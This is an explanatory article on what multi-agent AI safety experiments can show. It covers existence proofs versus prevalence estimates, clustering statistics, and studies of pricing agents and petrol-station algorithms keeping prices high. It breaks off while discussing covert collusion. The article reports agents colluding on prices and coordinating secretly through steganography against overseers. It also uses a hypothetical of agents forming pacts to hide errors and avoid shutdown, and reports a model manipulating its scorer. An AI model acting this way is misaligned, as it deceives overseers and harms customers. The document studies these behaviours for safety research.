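# Existence proofs and prevalence estimates in multi-agent AI safety experiments

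## What an experiment with several AI agents can show

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a task over many steps. Today it is usually a large language model with supporting software. It observes its environment, plans, calls tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter, and acts on the results. A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents that can affect one another through messages, shared files, markets or votes. The agents may be copies of one model under one owner, or products of different companies that interact for the first time on the open internet.

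Researchers have built many groups of AI agents in the laboratory to find out what can go wrong, and have seen the agents jointly fix prices, pass hidden messages, sabotage work and attack computer systems. People draw two different conclusions from these results: that the behaviour can happen, and that it will happen often once similar agents are in real use. One good observation is enough to show that it can happen, but estimating how often it will happen requires a count of the cases in which it occurred, the total number of cases, and some reason to think that laboratory conditions resemble real use.

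### Why a group can behave differently from its members

In a group, one agent's output becomes another's input. Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Microphysics*, trace the risks of agent populations to this loop, which is absent when agents are tested one at a time. For example, a population can amplify a falsehood that none of its agents would spread alone, because each agent responds to what its neighbours have already passed on.

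*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a Cooperative AI Foundation report, gives the fullest account of the group dynamics people fear. It sorts failures by the agents' goals and by what people want from the group. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal choose incompatible ways of reaching it. In conflict, agents with different goals reach an outcome even though another would have been better for some of them and worse for none. In collusion, agents cooperate where people wanted them to compete, as in a market. The report lists seven risk factors that can lead to these failures: private information, network effects, selection pressures, feedback between systems that adapt to each other, weak trust and commitment, group-level goals or abilities, and new security vulnerabilities.

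Two of their case studies measure how a group of agents can behave differently from its members. In the first, Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, on American rules for making way for emergency vehicles (pull right) and another on Indian rules (pull left), then put both in the same simulated road scenes. The pair failed in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. Each agent followed its own rule, so testing either one alone would not have revealed a fault. In the second, an experiment by Jones and colleagues on writing vulnerable code, a capable model with strict safeguards and a weaker model without them each succeeded less than 3% of the time, but together they succeeded 43% of the time. Hammond and colleagues classify that result as accumulation. They reserve the word "emergent" for behaviour that the whole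 exhibits and no part exhibits alone, and in early 2025 they knew of no case of collective agency among agents built on language models.

Eighteen months later, Anderson cited three real incidents involving several agents acting together in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*. He argues that groups often lack the safety properties of their members. For example, a group may not accept correction even if each agent in it does.

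Researchers often leave open whether the grouping caused a given failure. In *SoK*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems and audited 44 evaluations in detail. Of these, 21 studied attacks that could also be used against a single agent, but only six of the 21 tested the attack on a single agent for comparison. The other 15 show that the attack works on a group, but not whether it would work just as well on one agent.

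### Existence proofs, conditional rates and prevalence estimates

A hypothetical experiment can help distinguish the claims. A laboratory has fifty copies of one language model process a queue of insurance claims. The copies share a message board, check each other's work, and have been warned that the operator will switch off any agent with too many errors on its record. The laboratory performs 100 runs, each a single pass through the queue. In 60 of them, it finds that agents agreed on the board to approve each other's mistakes so that the human supervisor would see a clean record.

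The first pact is already an existence proof, an observation showing that a dynamic can occur under at least one stated set of conditions. The 60 in 100 is a conditional rate, meaning how often the dynamic occurs within one test condition. With 100 runs, the laboratory knows that rate only roughly, between 50% and 69%. A prevalence estimate would cover how often pacts occur across a defined population of deployments, such as all the claim-handling groups that insurers operate in a year. That population supplies the denominator, the total against which cases are counted, and the 100 runs give no information about it. The driving study also contains an existence proof and a conditional rate, 31 in 40, but no information on how often cars with American and Indian habits will share a road.

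Observing one pact between agents is enough to show that pacts are possible, but no number of runs without one can rule them out. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, explains this in terms of odds. If the laboratory's procedure has a 1% chance of reporting a pact where none exists, a reproduced sighting multiplies the odds that the agents are capable of a pact by 1/0.01, or 100. A run without a pact multiplies those odds by almost exactly 1, because when the behaviour is rare, agents that are capable of it are nearly as likely to produce such a run as agents that are not. A thousand runs without a pact are what one would expect whether the group never colludes or colludes once in a million runs.

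Clean runs put an upper bound on the rate of harm under the test conditions, but not under other conditions. Kaur argues that if all the harm occurs in situations that the test almost never includes and deployment almost always does, the test record stays clean while nearly every deployment fails. Applying the bound to deployment therefore requires a further assumption about how the test relates to deployment.

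A sighting has to be genuine, which is why reproduction matters, and it shows only what can happen under the conditions in which it occurred. The invented pact shows that fifty copies of one model can collude under threat of shutdown, but not that three agents from different companies can do so without that threat. Researchers who run such experiments often acknowledge the limits of their results. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026), a study of how groups of agents take actions that nobody properly authorised, states that its synthetic tasks do not establish how frequently the failures occur in deployed systems. Yang and colleagues give the same warning about all the literature they review.

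### From a conditional rate to prevalence

The bridge between the two kinds of number is the law of total probability. Divide all deployments into conditions that do not overlap and that together cover everything. Then

prevalence = Σ P(condition) × P(dynamic given condition)

where the sum runs over the conditions. For the insurance agents, take two conditions and count each deployment as a single run for now. Suppose that 0.01% of deployments combine a shared board with a threat of shutdown, and that pacts form in 60% of those. In all other deployments, pacts form at a rate of 0.001%. The first term is 0.0001 × 0.60, or 6 in 100,000. The second is 0.9999 × 0.00001, or very nearly 1 in 100,000. Prevalence is about 7 in 100,000.

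The experiment measured only the 60%. Hold that figure fixed and vary how common the threatening condition is:

| Share of deployments under threat | Pacts per 100,000 deployments, from those under threat | From all others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 600 | 1 | 601 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.06 | 1 | 1.06 |

The same conditional rate is compatible with totals that differ by a factor of more than 500. In the bottom row, the conditional rate hardly affects the total, which would have risen only from 1.06 to 1.1 if the laboratory had found pacts in every run. That total depends mostly on the 0.001% rate in ordinary conditions, which is far harder to measure because a tester would need about 100,000 ordinary runs to expect a single case.

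Extreme test conditions can matter even when they are rare. In the middle row, six of every seven pacts come from a situation that occurs in one deployment in 10,000. A tester who sampled 1,000 deployments at random would most likely miss it and report that all was well. A deliberate search for bad conditions finds the terms that could dominate the sum, but testers still have to find out how much weight each deserves.

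Those weights belong to the deployment distribution, the mix of models, tasks, group sizes, permissions and partners that agents meet in real use. For a single chatbot, a developer can at least sample its own traffic. For agents that deal with other people's agents, part of the condition lies outside any one company's records. Even in the simpler case, tests and use lie apart. Kaur compared the prompts in two well-known safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. (The queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison leaves open how close the benchmarks are to real attacks.)

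Hammond and colleagues write that to learn "how likely and severe multi-agent risks are", the field needs studies of how well tests and simulations match real deployments. Pierucci and colleagues propose a five-stage method that ends with a comparison with field data. Before that comparison, experiments vary one feature of the interaction at a time to find which conditions are sufficient to produce a dynamic.

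### What to count

Counting is harder for groups than for single agents, and the first difficulty is choosing a denominator. Suppose 60% of runs had a pact, and in each of those runs the pact involved ten of the fifty agents and forty of the 2,000 messages. The laboratory could then truthfully describe the same events as collusion in 60% of runs, among 12% of agents, or in 1.2% of messages.

Yang and colleagues found this ambiguity throughout the field. The most common security measure in their review is the attack success rate, but two benchmarks that both report 60% may be counting different events. They want authors to state whether each rate is per agent, per message or per run, and to define success. Single-model tests have the same problem. Kaur cites the model card for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model, which reported four harmful cases among 328 prompts. The testers had sampled five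 responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the published figures are not enough to calculate the rate per response, which is the rate users would experience.

The same rate per run can give different rates per deployment, depending on how the threat of shutdown is distributed. A real deployment may go through the queue a thousand times. If the threat turns up at random, independently in each run, then a prevalence of 7 in 100,000 runs means that just under 7% of deployments have at least one pact. If the threat is instead permanent in the 0.01% of deployments whose owners wrote it into the instructions, about 1% of all deployments have at least one, nearly all of them under ordinary conditions.

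The second difficulty is that agents in one run influence each other. A pact requires at least two agents, and once three have joined, a fourth has a reason to join. Fifty agents in one run therefore provide less information than fifty agents in fifty separate runs. The unit of observation, or what counts as one independent case, is usually the run.

A standard formula shows how much information is lost. Let n be the number of agents across all runs, m the number in each run, and ρ the correlation between two agents in the same run. At ρ = 0, one agent's conduct is no help in predicting another's; at ρ = 1, all agents in a run behave alike. Each agent adds its own variance to the run's total, plus a covariance with each of its m − 1 companions, so the variance of the overall average grows by the factor 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Statisticians call this factor the design effect. It goes back to Leslie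 Kish's work of 1965 on surveys that sample people in clusters, as *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. Dividing by it gives the effective sample size:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose the laboratory could run its fifty agents only 20 times, for a total of 1,000 agents. With ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.5 = 25.5, so the 1,000 agents are equivalent to about 39 independent observations. If 12% of them joined a pact, treating them as independent would give a margin of error of about 2 percentage points, while the corrected margin is about 10 points.

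Using 100 agents in each of the 20 runs raises the effective number of observations only from 39.2 to 39.6, whereas using 40 runs of 50 agents doubles it to 78. However many agents a run contains, it can never count as more than 1/ρ independent observations, which is two when ρ = 0.5. The same limit appears when researchers put one question to one model repeatedly. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that on one benchmark, ten ratings of the same item were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings.

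The value of 0.5 is invented, and real values depend on what one measures. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) had eight copies of a model discuss a budget for 30 rounds, then gave them a short, unrelated personality questionnaire. Their answers had shifted more than those of copies that received the same briefing but didn't talk. Much of the shift also appeared in copies that wrote to themselves for as long, and the remaining difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The correlation between agents in a run was between −0.079 and 0.129, which gives a design effect of at most 1.91. At the top of that range, the laboratory's 1,000 agents would provide as much information as about 137 independent agents. The correlation is probably higher for joining a pact than for answering a personality questionnaire, because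 joining a pact by definition depends on other agents.

Since nobody knows ρ in advance, it is safest to reduce each run to one number and do the statistics on those numbers. Zheng and colleagues recommend treating each interacting population as a single replicate. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) gives the same advice for computer networks, where a million data packets from one run are one experimental unit observed a million times. Researchers have been slow to adopt this practice. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) criticises earlier simulations of agent societies for relying on a single run, and uses 30 runs itself.

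Independent runs do not remove every dependence. All 100 runs of the insurance experiment share one scenario, with one wording of the threat and one layout of the board. They pin down the rate in that scenario and are a sample of one from the scenarios that the laboratory might have written. The agent-safety benchmark *AgentS4D* (2026) faces this problem openly: its 328 test cases derive from 76 tasks, so its authors compute their margins of error by resampling tasks. (Failures can also strike many deployments at once when all of them use the same model, which matters for the size of a loss as well as for the count.)

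### What agents can do and what they tend to do

Conditional rates also depend on the strength of elicitation, the deliberate arrangement of prompts, incentives or tools to bring a behaviour out. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes capability, which is what a system can do, from propensity, which is what it tends to do. In one hypothetical variation on the insurance experiment, the laboratory orders the agents to form a pact and supplies a template, and 98 of 100 runs produce a pact. In another, it removes the threat, and no run does. The 98% measures capability under strong elicitation. The 60% and the zero are evidence about propensity, which varies with the situation. All three are conditional rates and enter the sum in the same way, but the 98% is weighted by the share of deployments in which somebody orders agents to collude.

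Hammond and colleagues report a small experiment in which a model's behaviour changed while its knowledge stayed the same. They trained Llama 2 7B, an early open model from Meta, on 120 synthetic documents that mentioned how hidden instructions can manipulate a language model. They then asked it to write film reviews that would earn the highest possible score. The model tried to manipulate the scorer in 4% of cases when they told it that another language model would do the scoring, and in none when they told it that a human would.

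*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) shows formally why capabilities and propensities need different scales. For a capability, the chance of success always rises with the system's level θ, along the curve σ(a(θ − b)), where σ is the S-shaped logistic function, b is the difficulty of the task and a sets the steepness. For a propensity, the paper multiplies two such curves, σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)), and rescales the product, so that success is likely only when θ lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. Trust among the insurance agents would behave like a propensity, because with too little of it they would recheck everything and stall the queue, and with too much they would approve each other's errors.

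Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also object to the usual practice of reporting a propensity as one average score. The score depends on the mix of situations in the test, which is the weighting problem again, and a low score can reflect either unwillingness or inability. If pacts are rare in the insurance experiment, the agents may have no inclination to collude, or they may lack the skill to arrange it. If they lack the skill, the low rate gives little reassurance about the next model, which may be more capable.

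The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI makes the same distinction. According to a summary by the law firm BCLP, it lists a model's capabilities, such as offensive cyber skills, and its propensities, such as "lawlessness", as separate sources of systemic risk. Developers publish little about the capabilities or propensities of groups of agents. In the system cards that accompany new models, Anderson found only two multi-agent evaluations: some basic capability tests for Anthropic's Opus 5, and Vending Bench Arena, a simulated contest between agents that run competing businesses.

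## Price collusion between pricing agents

Pricing research has come closer than any other work on groups of AI agents to measuring how often collusion occurs outside the laboratory. Since 2020, economists have run many variations of one simulated market, so results for different kinds of agent can be compared. One team has also looked for collusion in German petrol station prices.

### The repeated pricing game

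In the simulated market, a few sellers offer similar products. In each round they all set a price at the same moment, then see one another's prices and their own sales. Economists call this a Bertrand game, and they repeat it for hundreds, thousands or even millions of rounds. Most of the experiments below take their demand formula from a 2020 paper by Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello. As Lee (2026) restates it in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, the share of customers who buy from seller i is

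q_i = exp((a − p_i)/μ) / [Σ_j exp((a − p_j)/μ) + exp(a₀/μ)]

where p_i is the seller's price, a is the quality of the products and a₀ is the appeal of buying nothing. The parameter μ measures how different the products seem to customers: the smaller it is, the more readily they switch to a cheaper seller. The usual settings are a = 2, a₀ = 0 and μ = 0.25, with a cost of $1 per unit.

The formula gives two benchmark prices. At the competitive price, no seller could earn more in a single round by changing its own price alone. With two sellers, that price is $1.47. The monopoly price, which a single owner of both firms would choose, is $1.92. Price lift is the percentage by which the agents' average price exceeds the competitive price, so monopoly pricing is a lift of 31%. Some papers instead report a collusion index based on profits, which is 0 at the competitive profit and 1 at the monopoly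 profit.

When both sellers charge $1.92, each earns about 34 cents per potential customer in each round, compared with 22 cents at $1.47. However, if one seller cuts its price to $1.65 while its rival stays at $1.92, it earns 41 cents and the rival earns 20. Both sellers therefore have a reason to undercut in a single round. When rounds repeat, the rival can respond with its own cuts, and the profit lost in later rounds can outweigh the gain from undercutting. Sellers can keep prices high this way without exchanging messages, which matters legally because antitrust law generally requires an agreement.

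### Simple learning algorithms

Calvano and his co-authors gave each seller a Q-learning agent, a simple kind of AI that is much older than language models. The agent keeps a table with a value for every combination of the last round's prices and its own next price. After each round, it moves the value of the price it chose towards the profit it earned plus the discounted value of the best price available next. It usually picks the price with the highest value, but early in training it often tries random ones. Nobody told the agents to cooperate, and they could not communicate, yet they settled on prices well above the competitive level.

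High prices alone do not prove collusion, since an agent may have failed to learn that a lower price would earn more. The team therefore forced one trained agent to cut its price. The other agent cut its price too, and both then returned to the high price. This test is the main evidence that these agents had learned to punish undercutting. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) repeated it with much the same result.

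Critics doubted that this would happen in real markets, partly because training took so long. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) puts training at about a million rounds, which would take 114 years if prices changed about once an hour, as German petrol prices do. Other researchers responded with algorithms that learn faster. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) cites simulations in which deep Q-learning, which replaces Q-learning's table with a neural network, reached similar prices sooner. The algorithms in *Convergence to collusion* also learned much faster, but they colluded in only some of the runs.

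It was also unclear whether Q-learning resembles what firms use. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) finds little evidence that Q-learning is widespread, and cites work in which Q-learning agents did not collude if they tried enough random prices. Critics could accept the existence proof and still doubt that any real seller would meet its conditions.

### Language models

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) showed that language models need no such training. They put two GPT-4 agents in the same market for 300 rounds at a time. Each agent received up to 100 rounds of price history and its own notes from the previous round, and was told to maximise long-run profit. The prompt did not mention collusion or that the rival was also a machine. The agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level.

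The wording of the prompt affected how far prices rose. Fish and colleagues ran 21 simulations with each of two versions, one repeating that the agent should protect profitability and the other stating that undercutting a competitor usually means selling more. A business could write either version without thinking about collusion. Both led to high prices, but the first led to higher ones, with profits close to the monopoly level. To avoid counting two interacting agents as independent, they tested the price difference using only one firm from each run.

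To find out why the agents kept prices high, Fish and colleagues restarted finished runs from an early round and replaced one agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. That agent then set substantially higher prices than it had originally. Concern about price wars therefore helps cause the high prices, although only 239 of some 88,000 sentences in the agents' plans used the phrase "price war" or "pricing war".

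These GPT-4 results are nearly three years old, but Fish and colleagues have since reported similar ones with GPT-5.2. Training time is largely no longer a problem. In a later experiment, two language models took an average of 195 rounds to settle on a high price, or about eight days at one price change an hour.

Another objection applies to both language models and Q-learning. In most of these experiments, all the sellers used the same software with the same settings, and copies of one program may predict each other unusually easily. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, describes a test that paired a Q-learning agent with a faster-learning neural-network version. The faster agent exploited the slower one instead of colluding with it. In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) let sellers choose among trained strategies and gave them limited time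 to adapt to each other. When sellers had equal costs, rational choices could still lead to collusion with every type of algorithm tested, including language models. Unequal costs greatly reduced collusion among Q-learning agents.

People may also interfere with collusion between pricing algorithms. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants could choose whether to let an algorithm set their prices. In one version, prices rose at first but fell in later games as people overrode or undercut the algorithm. The paper suggests treating this result as a lower bound on the risk, since firms that expect an algorithm to collude profitably would be more eager to adopt it.

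### What happens when the sellers differ

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) test the objection about identical agents most directly, in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*. They ran 100 simulations, ten for each of ten combinations of sellers, using more than 2,000 hours of computing time. The agents ran on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. Each simulation ended when the sellers' prices stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds at the latest.

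Keppo and colleagues chose which differences to test with the help of a simple model. Let δ be the weight that a seller gives to the next round's profit relative to this round's, and let ρ be the chance that its rival notices a price cut. Suppose that once a rival notices a cut, both sellers charge the competitive price for ever. Keeping the price high is then worthwhile if

δ ≥ (π_cut − π_high) / [(π_cut − π_high) + ρ(π_high − π_low)]

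where π_cut is the profit from undercutting, π_high the profit from colluding and π_low the profit from competing. With the profits given earlier (41, 34 and 22 cents) and a rival that notices every cut, δ must be at least 7/19, or just under 0.4. If the rival notices only one cut in ten, the threshold rises to roughly 0.85. If it never notices, no seller is patient enough to resist undercutting. Collusion should therefore weaken when one seller is impatient or cannot see the other's prices.

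The experiments agreed with both predictions:

| Two sellers | Average price | Price lift | Rounds until prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both patient | $1.80 | 22% | 195 |
| Both short-sighted | $1.47 | about 0% | 159 |
| One patient, one short-sighted | $1.62 | 10% | 141 |
| One sees rival's past prices, one does not | $1.58 | 7% | 151 |
| One larger model, one smaller | $1.78 | 21% | 458 |
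| Language model and fixed Q-learning agent | $1.51 | 2% | never |
| Language model and Q-learning agent that keeps learning | $1.58 | 8% | never |

In the prompts, a patient seller had δ = 0.95 and a short-sighted one had δ = 0, so only the current round's profit counted. This difference in patience more than halved the lift but did not remove it. Real competitors can differ in the same way. For example, a start-up that needs revenue this month may ignore a threat that would deter an established chain.

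Unequal access to data had a slightly larger effect. In one typical run, the seller that couldn't see its rival's past prices stayed at about $1.60 and did not respond when the rival tried raising its price. The better-informed seller eventually settled at $1.55 and took some of the other seller's customers. Such differences are common in business, since data companies sell detailed competitor prices to some clients and only broad averages to others. If all the sellers subscribe to the same detailed service, this obstacle to collusion disappears.

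When a 32-billion-parameter model faced a 14-billion-parameter one, prices took more than twice as long to settle but ended almost as high. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe most closely, the larger model held a steady price early on and the smaller one gradually followed it. A market is therefore not protected from collusion just because some firms pay for better models than others.

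Pairing a language model with a Q-learning agent prevented prices from settling. The language model tried to hold a steady high price, but the Q-learning agent kept changing its own. This suggests that the risk of collusion could grow as sellers who still use older pricing software replace it.

Keppo and colleagues also varied the number of patient sellers, and conclude that adding competitors breaks up collusion. Their figures show this less clearly than the conclusion suggests, because the researchers measure every lift against $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, and the competitive price falls as sellers join. Lee calculates it as $1.33 for four sellers, and the same formula gives about $1.37 for three and $1.31 for five.

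| Sellers | Price reached | Lift as reported, over $1.47 | Competitive price for this number | Lift over that price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | 22% | $1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | $2.00 | 36% | $1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | $1.63 | 11% | $1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | $1.51 | 3% | $1.31 | 15% |

With the corrected benchmark, customers would have overpaid whether the market had two, three, four or five sellers. Four sellers had as large a lift as two, and five were still well above the competitive price. Three sellers reached $2.00, the monopoly price for a market of three. Competition did have some effect. Four sellers took 542 rounds to settle, and five never settled. Two sellers got about three quarters of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price, compared with about two fifths for four sellers and a quarter for five.

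### Collusion in larger groups

*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, August 2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight agents had identical wholesale costs and each was supposed to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents used a public board of listings to match each other's prices to the penny.

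The agreement on minimum prices is a clear existence proof of collusion by language models that can talk to each other. The evidence from the version without a communication channel is weaker, because competing sellers of the same product also tend to charge the same price. Matching prices are a sign of collusion only if the shared price is high. Anthropic calls the behaviour collusion, but doesn't report how far prices rose or how many runs it performed. Its result therefore cannot show whether Keppo and colleagues' five sellers failed to settle because of the group's size or the model they used.

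### Results with other models and set-ups

Keppo and colleagues ran each condition ten times, and prices varied little between runs, so their averages are precise. Those averages describe one model in one simulated market. When they repeated the main comparisons with GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, differences between sellers again reduced the lift, but it started much higher. Two patient agents reached 57% above the competitive price, more than a monopolist would charge. The lift fell to 36% when one seller was short-sighted and to 42% when one had less data, both still above the 22% that two identical DeepSeek agents reached. A simple instruction to avoid collusion lowered the price to $1.04, just above cost.

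Sellers may also buy their models from different companies. Lee tested this by running 11 combinations of cheap models from four providers, 20 times each, in markets of four sellers. When all four sellers used the same model, Claude agents averaged 0.79 on the collusion index and Gemini agents 0.72, compared with 0.24 for DeepSeek. In most runs, the GPT agents' prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that they lost customers, so their average of −0.15 does not mean that they competed. None of their 20 runs settled.

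Mixing the models did not reliably reduce collusion. The average index was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in uniform ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A market of two Gemini and two Claude agents scored 0.92, higher than either model with copies of itself, while a market with one agent from each provider scored only 0.02. Lee attributes the 0.92 score to Gemini agents opening at a high price and both models largely ceasing to respond to price cuts after about 30 rounds, so prices stay at the level they have reached by then. With seven mixed markets to compare, the evidence for any one combination is weak. Still, the results give little support to the idea that using several providers is enough to protect customers.

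How a firm connects a model to its prices can matter as much as which model it chooses. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied a harsher market, in which the cheapest seller gets every customer. Agents that set one price per round and saw the full history of their rival's prices could keep prices high. Other agents saw only summaries of their own profits and chose a probability distribution over prices every 25 rounds. When these agents faced each other, prices fell towards the competitive level. An auditor who knew only the model and the prompt could not have predicted in which market the agents would collude.

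Pricing agents in real markets may also be less varied than the critics assume. A few companies supply most of the leading language models, so competitors may well use the same one. In *LLM Collusion*, Cao and Hu (2026) analyse a mathematical model of two sellers who follow the advice of one pretrained language model, which the developer retrains from time to time. If its recommendations are consistent enough, the market can settle at either competitive or collusive prices, depending on the language model's initial leaning.

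None of these simulations contains information about how often each combination of sellers occurs in real markets, which an estimate of prevalence would need.

### German petrol stations

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied a real market, German petrol stations. The stations must report every price change to a public authority, and AI pricing software became widely available to them in 2017, so the researchers could compare prices before and after. But nobody had published a list of the stations that used the software.

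The team inferred adoption from each station's behaviour, using a method that two of its members, Clark and Ershov (2023), explain in an article for competition lawyers. For each station, they looked for the week of the most abrupt change in each of four measures: how often it changed prices in a day, how fast it responded to competitors, how strongly its prices followed the cost of crude oil, and how strongly they followed the local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures changed abruptly within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this test, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, when the software was spreading.

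Adopters may differ from other stations in ways that also affect profits, such as having better managers, so the team used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted to predict whether a given station would. A brand's head office may help its stations pay for new software, and its decision shouldn't depend on how well one local manager runs a station. Using this method, the team found that adoption raised margins (the retail price minus the wholesale price) by roughly 15%.

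Higher margins could simply mean that the software is better at predicting demand. If so, a station without local competitors should benefit too. Assad and colleagues found that margins rose only at stations with competitors. In markets with two or three stations, they rose only if every station had adopted, and then by almost 40%. After adoption, stations also became quicker to match a competitor's price cut, but no quicker to match a price rise. That would make undercutting less profitable, as the theory of collusion requires. (Speed of response was also one of the signs used to identify adopters, so some change of this kind was to be expected.)

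The estimates varied with the method. In a draft of the paper, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) used three measures instead of four and classed about 30% of stations as adopters. They estimated that margins rose 9% overall and 38% in two-station markets where both stations had adopted. An even earlier version, listed under Assad's name, gave 28% for those two-station markets. In every version, margins rose where all the competitors had adopted. The inference could still be wrong if some brands changed their pricing strategy in 2017 for other reasons, since their stations might look like adopters. The authors also say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any software company or petrol brand.

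More recent evidence from real markets is harder to connect to AI agents. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Adams, Fang, Liu and Wang, which found that firms that adopted AI pricing increased their markups faster than other firms. *Negotiating Coordination* (Byrne, 2026) describes petrol retailers that settled into stable, higher profits after three years of price wars and experiments. The study is about how firms use prices to communicate and does not isolate the effect of AI. PYMNTS, a trade news site, reports that drivers in California have sued fuel retailers over an AI pricing platform that allegedly used competitors' data. The drivers claim that the platform raised prices by as much as 30 cents a gallon in some areas, but no court has ruled on this yet.

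### What the field study could and could not measure

The German study measured what real customers paid in a market with human managers, changing costs and a natural mix of adopters and non-adopters that no simulation could have supplied. Because the data covered every petrol station in the country, researchers can also calculate the share of two-station markets in which both stations adopted, which no simulation could reveal. If the 20% of stations that adopted had been scattered at random, that share would have been only 4%. Adoption followed brands, so the true share may be quite different.

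Even so, the study did not estimate how often collusion occurs. The rise of almost 40% is an average over markets in which every station had adopted. Margins could have risen by that much in all of these markets, or by twice as much in half of them and not at all in the rest. There would be twice as many colluding markets in the first case as in the second.

The study also does not show how much the similarity of the agents matters. Its data did not identify the software each station used. One supplier's product was widely adopted in Germany, according to Harrington (2024), so competing stations may often have used the same program. If collusion depended on sharing a program, the result would provide little evidence about markets in which sellers use different ones.

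The data end in 2018, before any business could have used a modern language model to set prices. In their 2020 draft, Assad and colleagues found that margins began to rise only about a year after all the stations in a market had adopted pricing algorithms. They took the delay as a sign that the algorithms were gradually learning to collude. Language models can reach high prices within a few hundred rounds, so researchers may find no such delay in future studies and will need another way to tell collusion from other causes of higher margins. They will also need to know which models and prompts the sellers use, since both had large effects in the laboratory. Some businesses have begun to use generative AI for pricing, including the airlines Delta and Virgin Atlantic and the Chinese second-hand marketplace Xianyu, but Keppo and colleagues judged in January 2026 that such uses were too recent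 to have produced large-scale public data.

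## Covert collusion between language model agents

In covert collusion, agents coordinate for their own advantage, against the interests of others, and hide this from whoever oversees them. Researchers have produced it in the laboratory several times, which shows that agents are capable of it. In most of the pricing experiments, agents kept prices high without exchanging a message. The collusion experiments differ in how much the researchers supplied before the collusion appeared.

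*Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea of agents colluding through steganography, or hiding messages in ordinary-looking text, and found that the models of the time had only limited skill at it. The paper also explains why an agent might collude secretly without any wish to deceive. Suppose the agent's objective is the sum of a main goal, such as investment returns, and a term for obeying the rules. Collusion raises returns whether or not it is secret, but is penalised only if an overseer notices it. Secret collusion then scores higher than honest work. If the penalty is larger than the gain, honest work scores higher than open collusion, so training on this objective favours secrecy. The argument does not show how many real deployments create such an incentive.

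### A ladder of claims

People make four claims about covert collusion, each harder to support than the one before:

1. Agents can coordinate covertly when told to.
2. They do so when given a secret channel and an incentive.
3. They do so unprompted.
4. They do so in deployment.

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) simulated workplaces where all the agents are supposed to cooperate, and gave two of them a private channel. Some pairs were told to pursue their joint interest, and others received no such instruction. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) offered agents in competitive games a secret tool that they were free to refuse. *Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) measured how often one agent could recover a confidential fact that its partner had been told to withhold. The success rate ranged from 98.8%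 with some models to no better than guessing with others.

| Study | Instruction | Private channel | Reward for colluding | Claim it tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motwani and colleagues | Perform the skills involved | Varies | Varies | Agents can when told to |
| Nakamura and colleagues, prompted pairs | Maximise the pair's joint reward | Supplied | Yes | Agents can when told to |
| Zeng and Rudzicz | Accept or refuse a secret tool | Offered | A higher score | Agents do with a channel and an incentive |
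| Dineen and colleagues | Keep the fact confidential | None | A shared reward if the fact gets through | Agents do with an incentive alone |
| Nakamura and colleagues, unprompted pairs | None beyond the group's task | Supplied | None | Agents do unprompted, given a channel |

The private-channel version of Anthropic's pricing game also belongs with the experiments that supplied a channel and an incentive. The experiment by Dineen and colleagues falls between two steps of the ladder because its agents had no private channel and disobeyed an explicit instruction, but the task rewarded them for disobeying.

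None of these studies has data from deployment. The closest case is the unsanctioned coordination among OpenAI's agents in July 2026, but a single incident is not enough to estimate a rate.

### Measuring collusion by what the group loses

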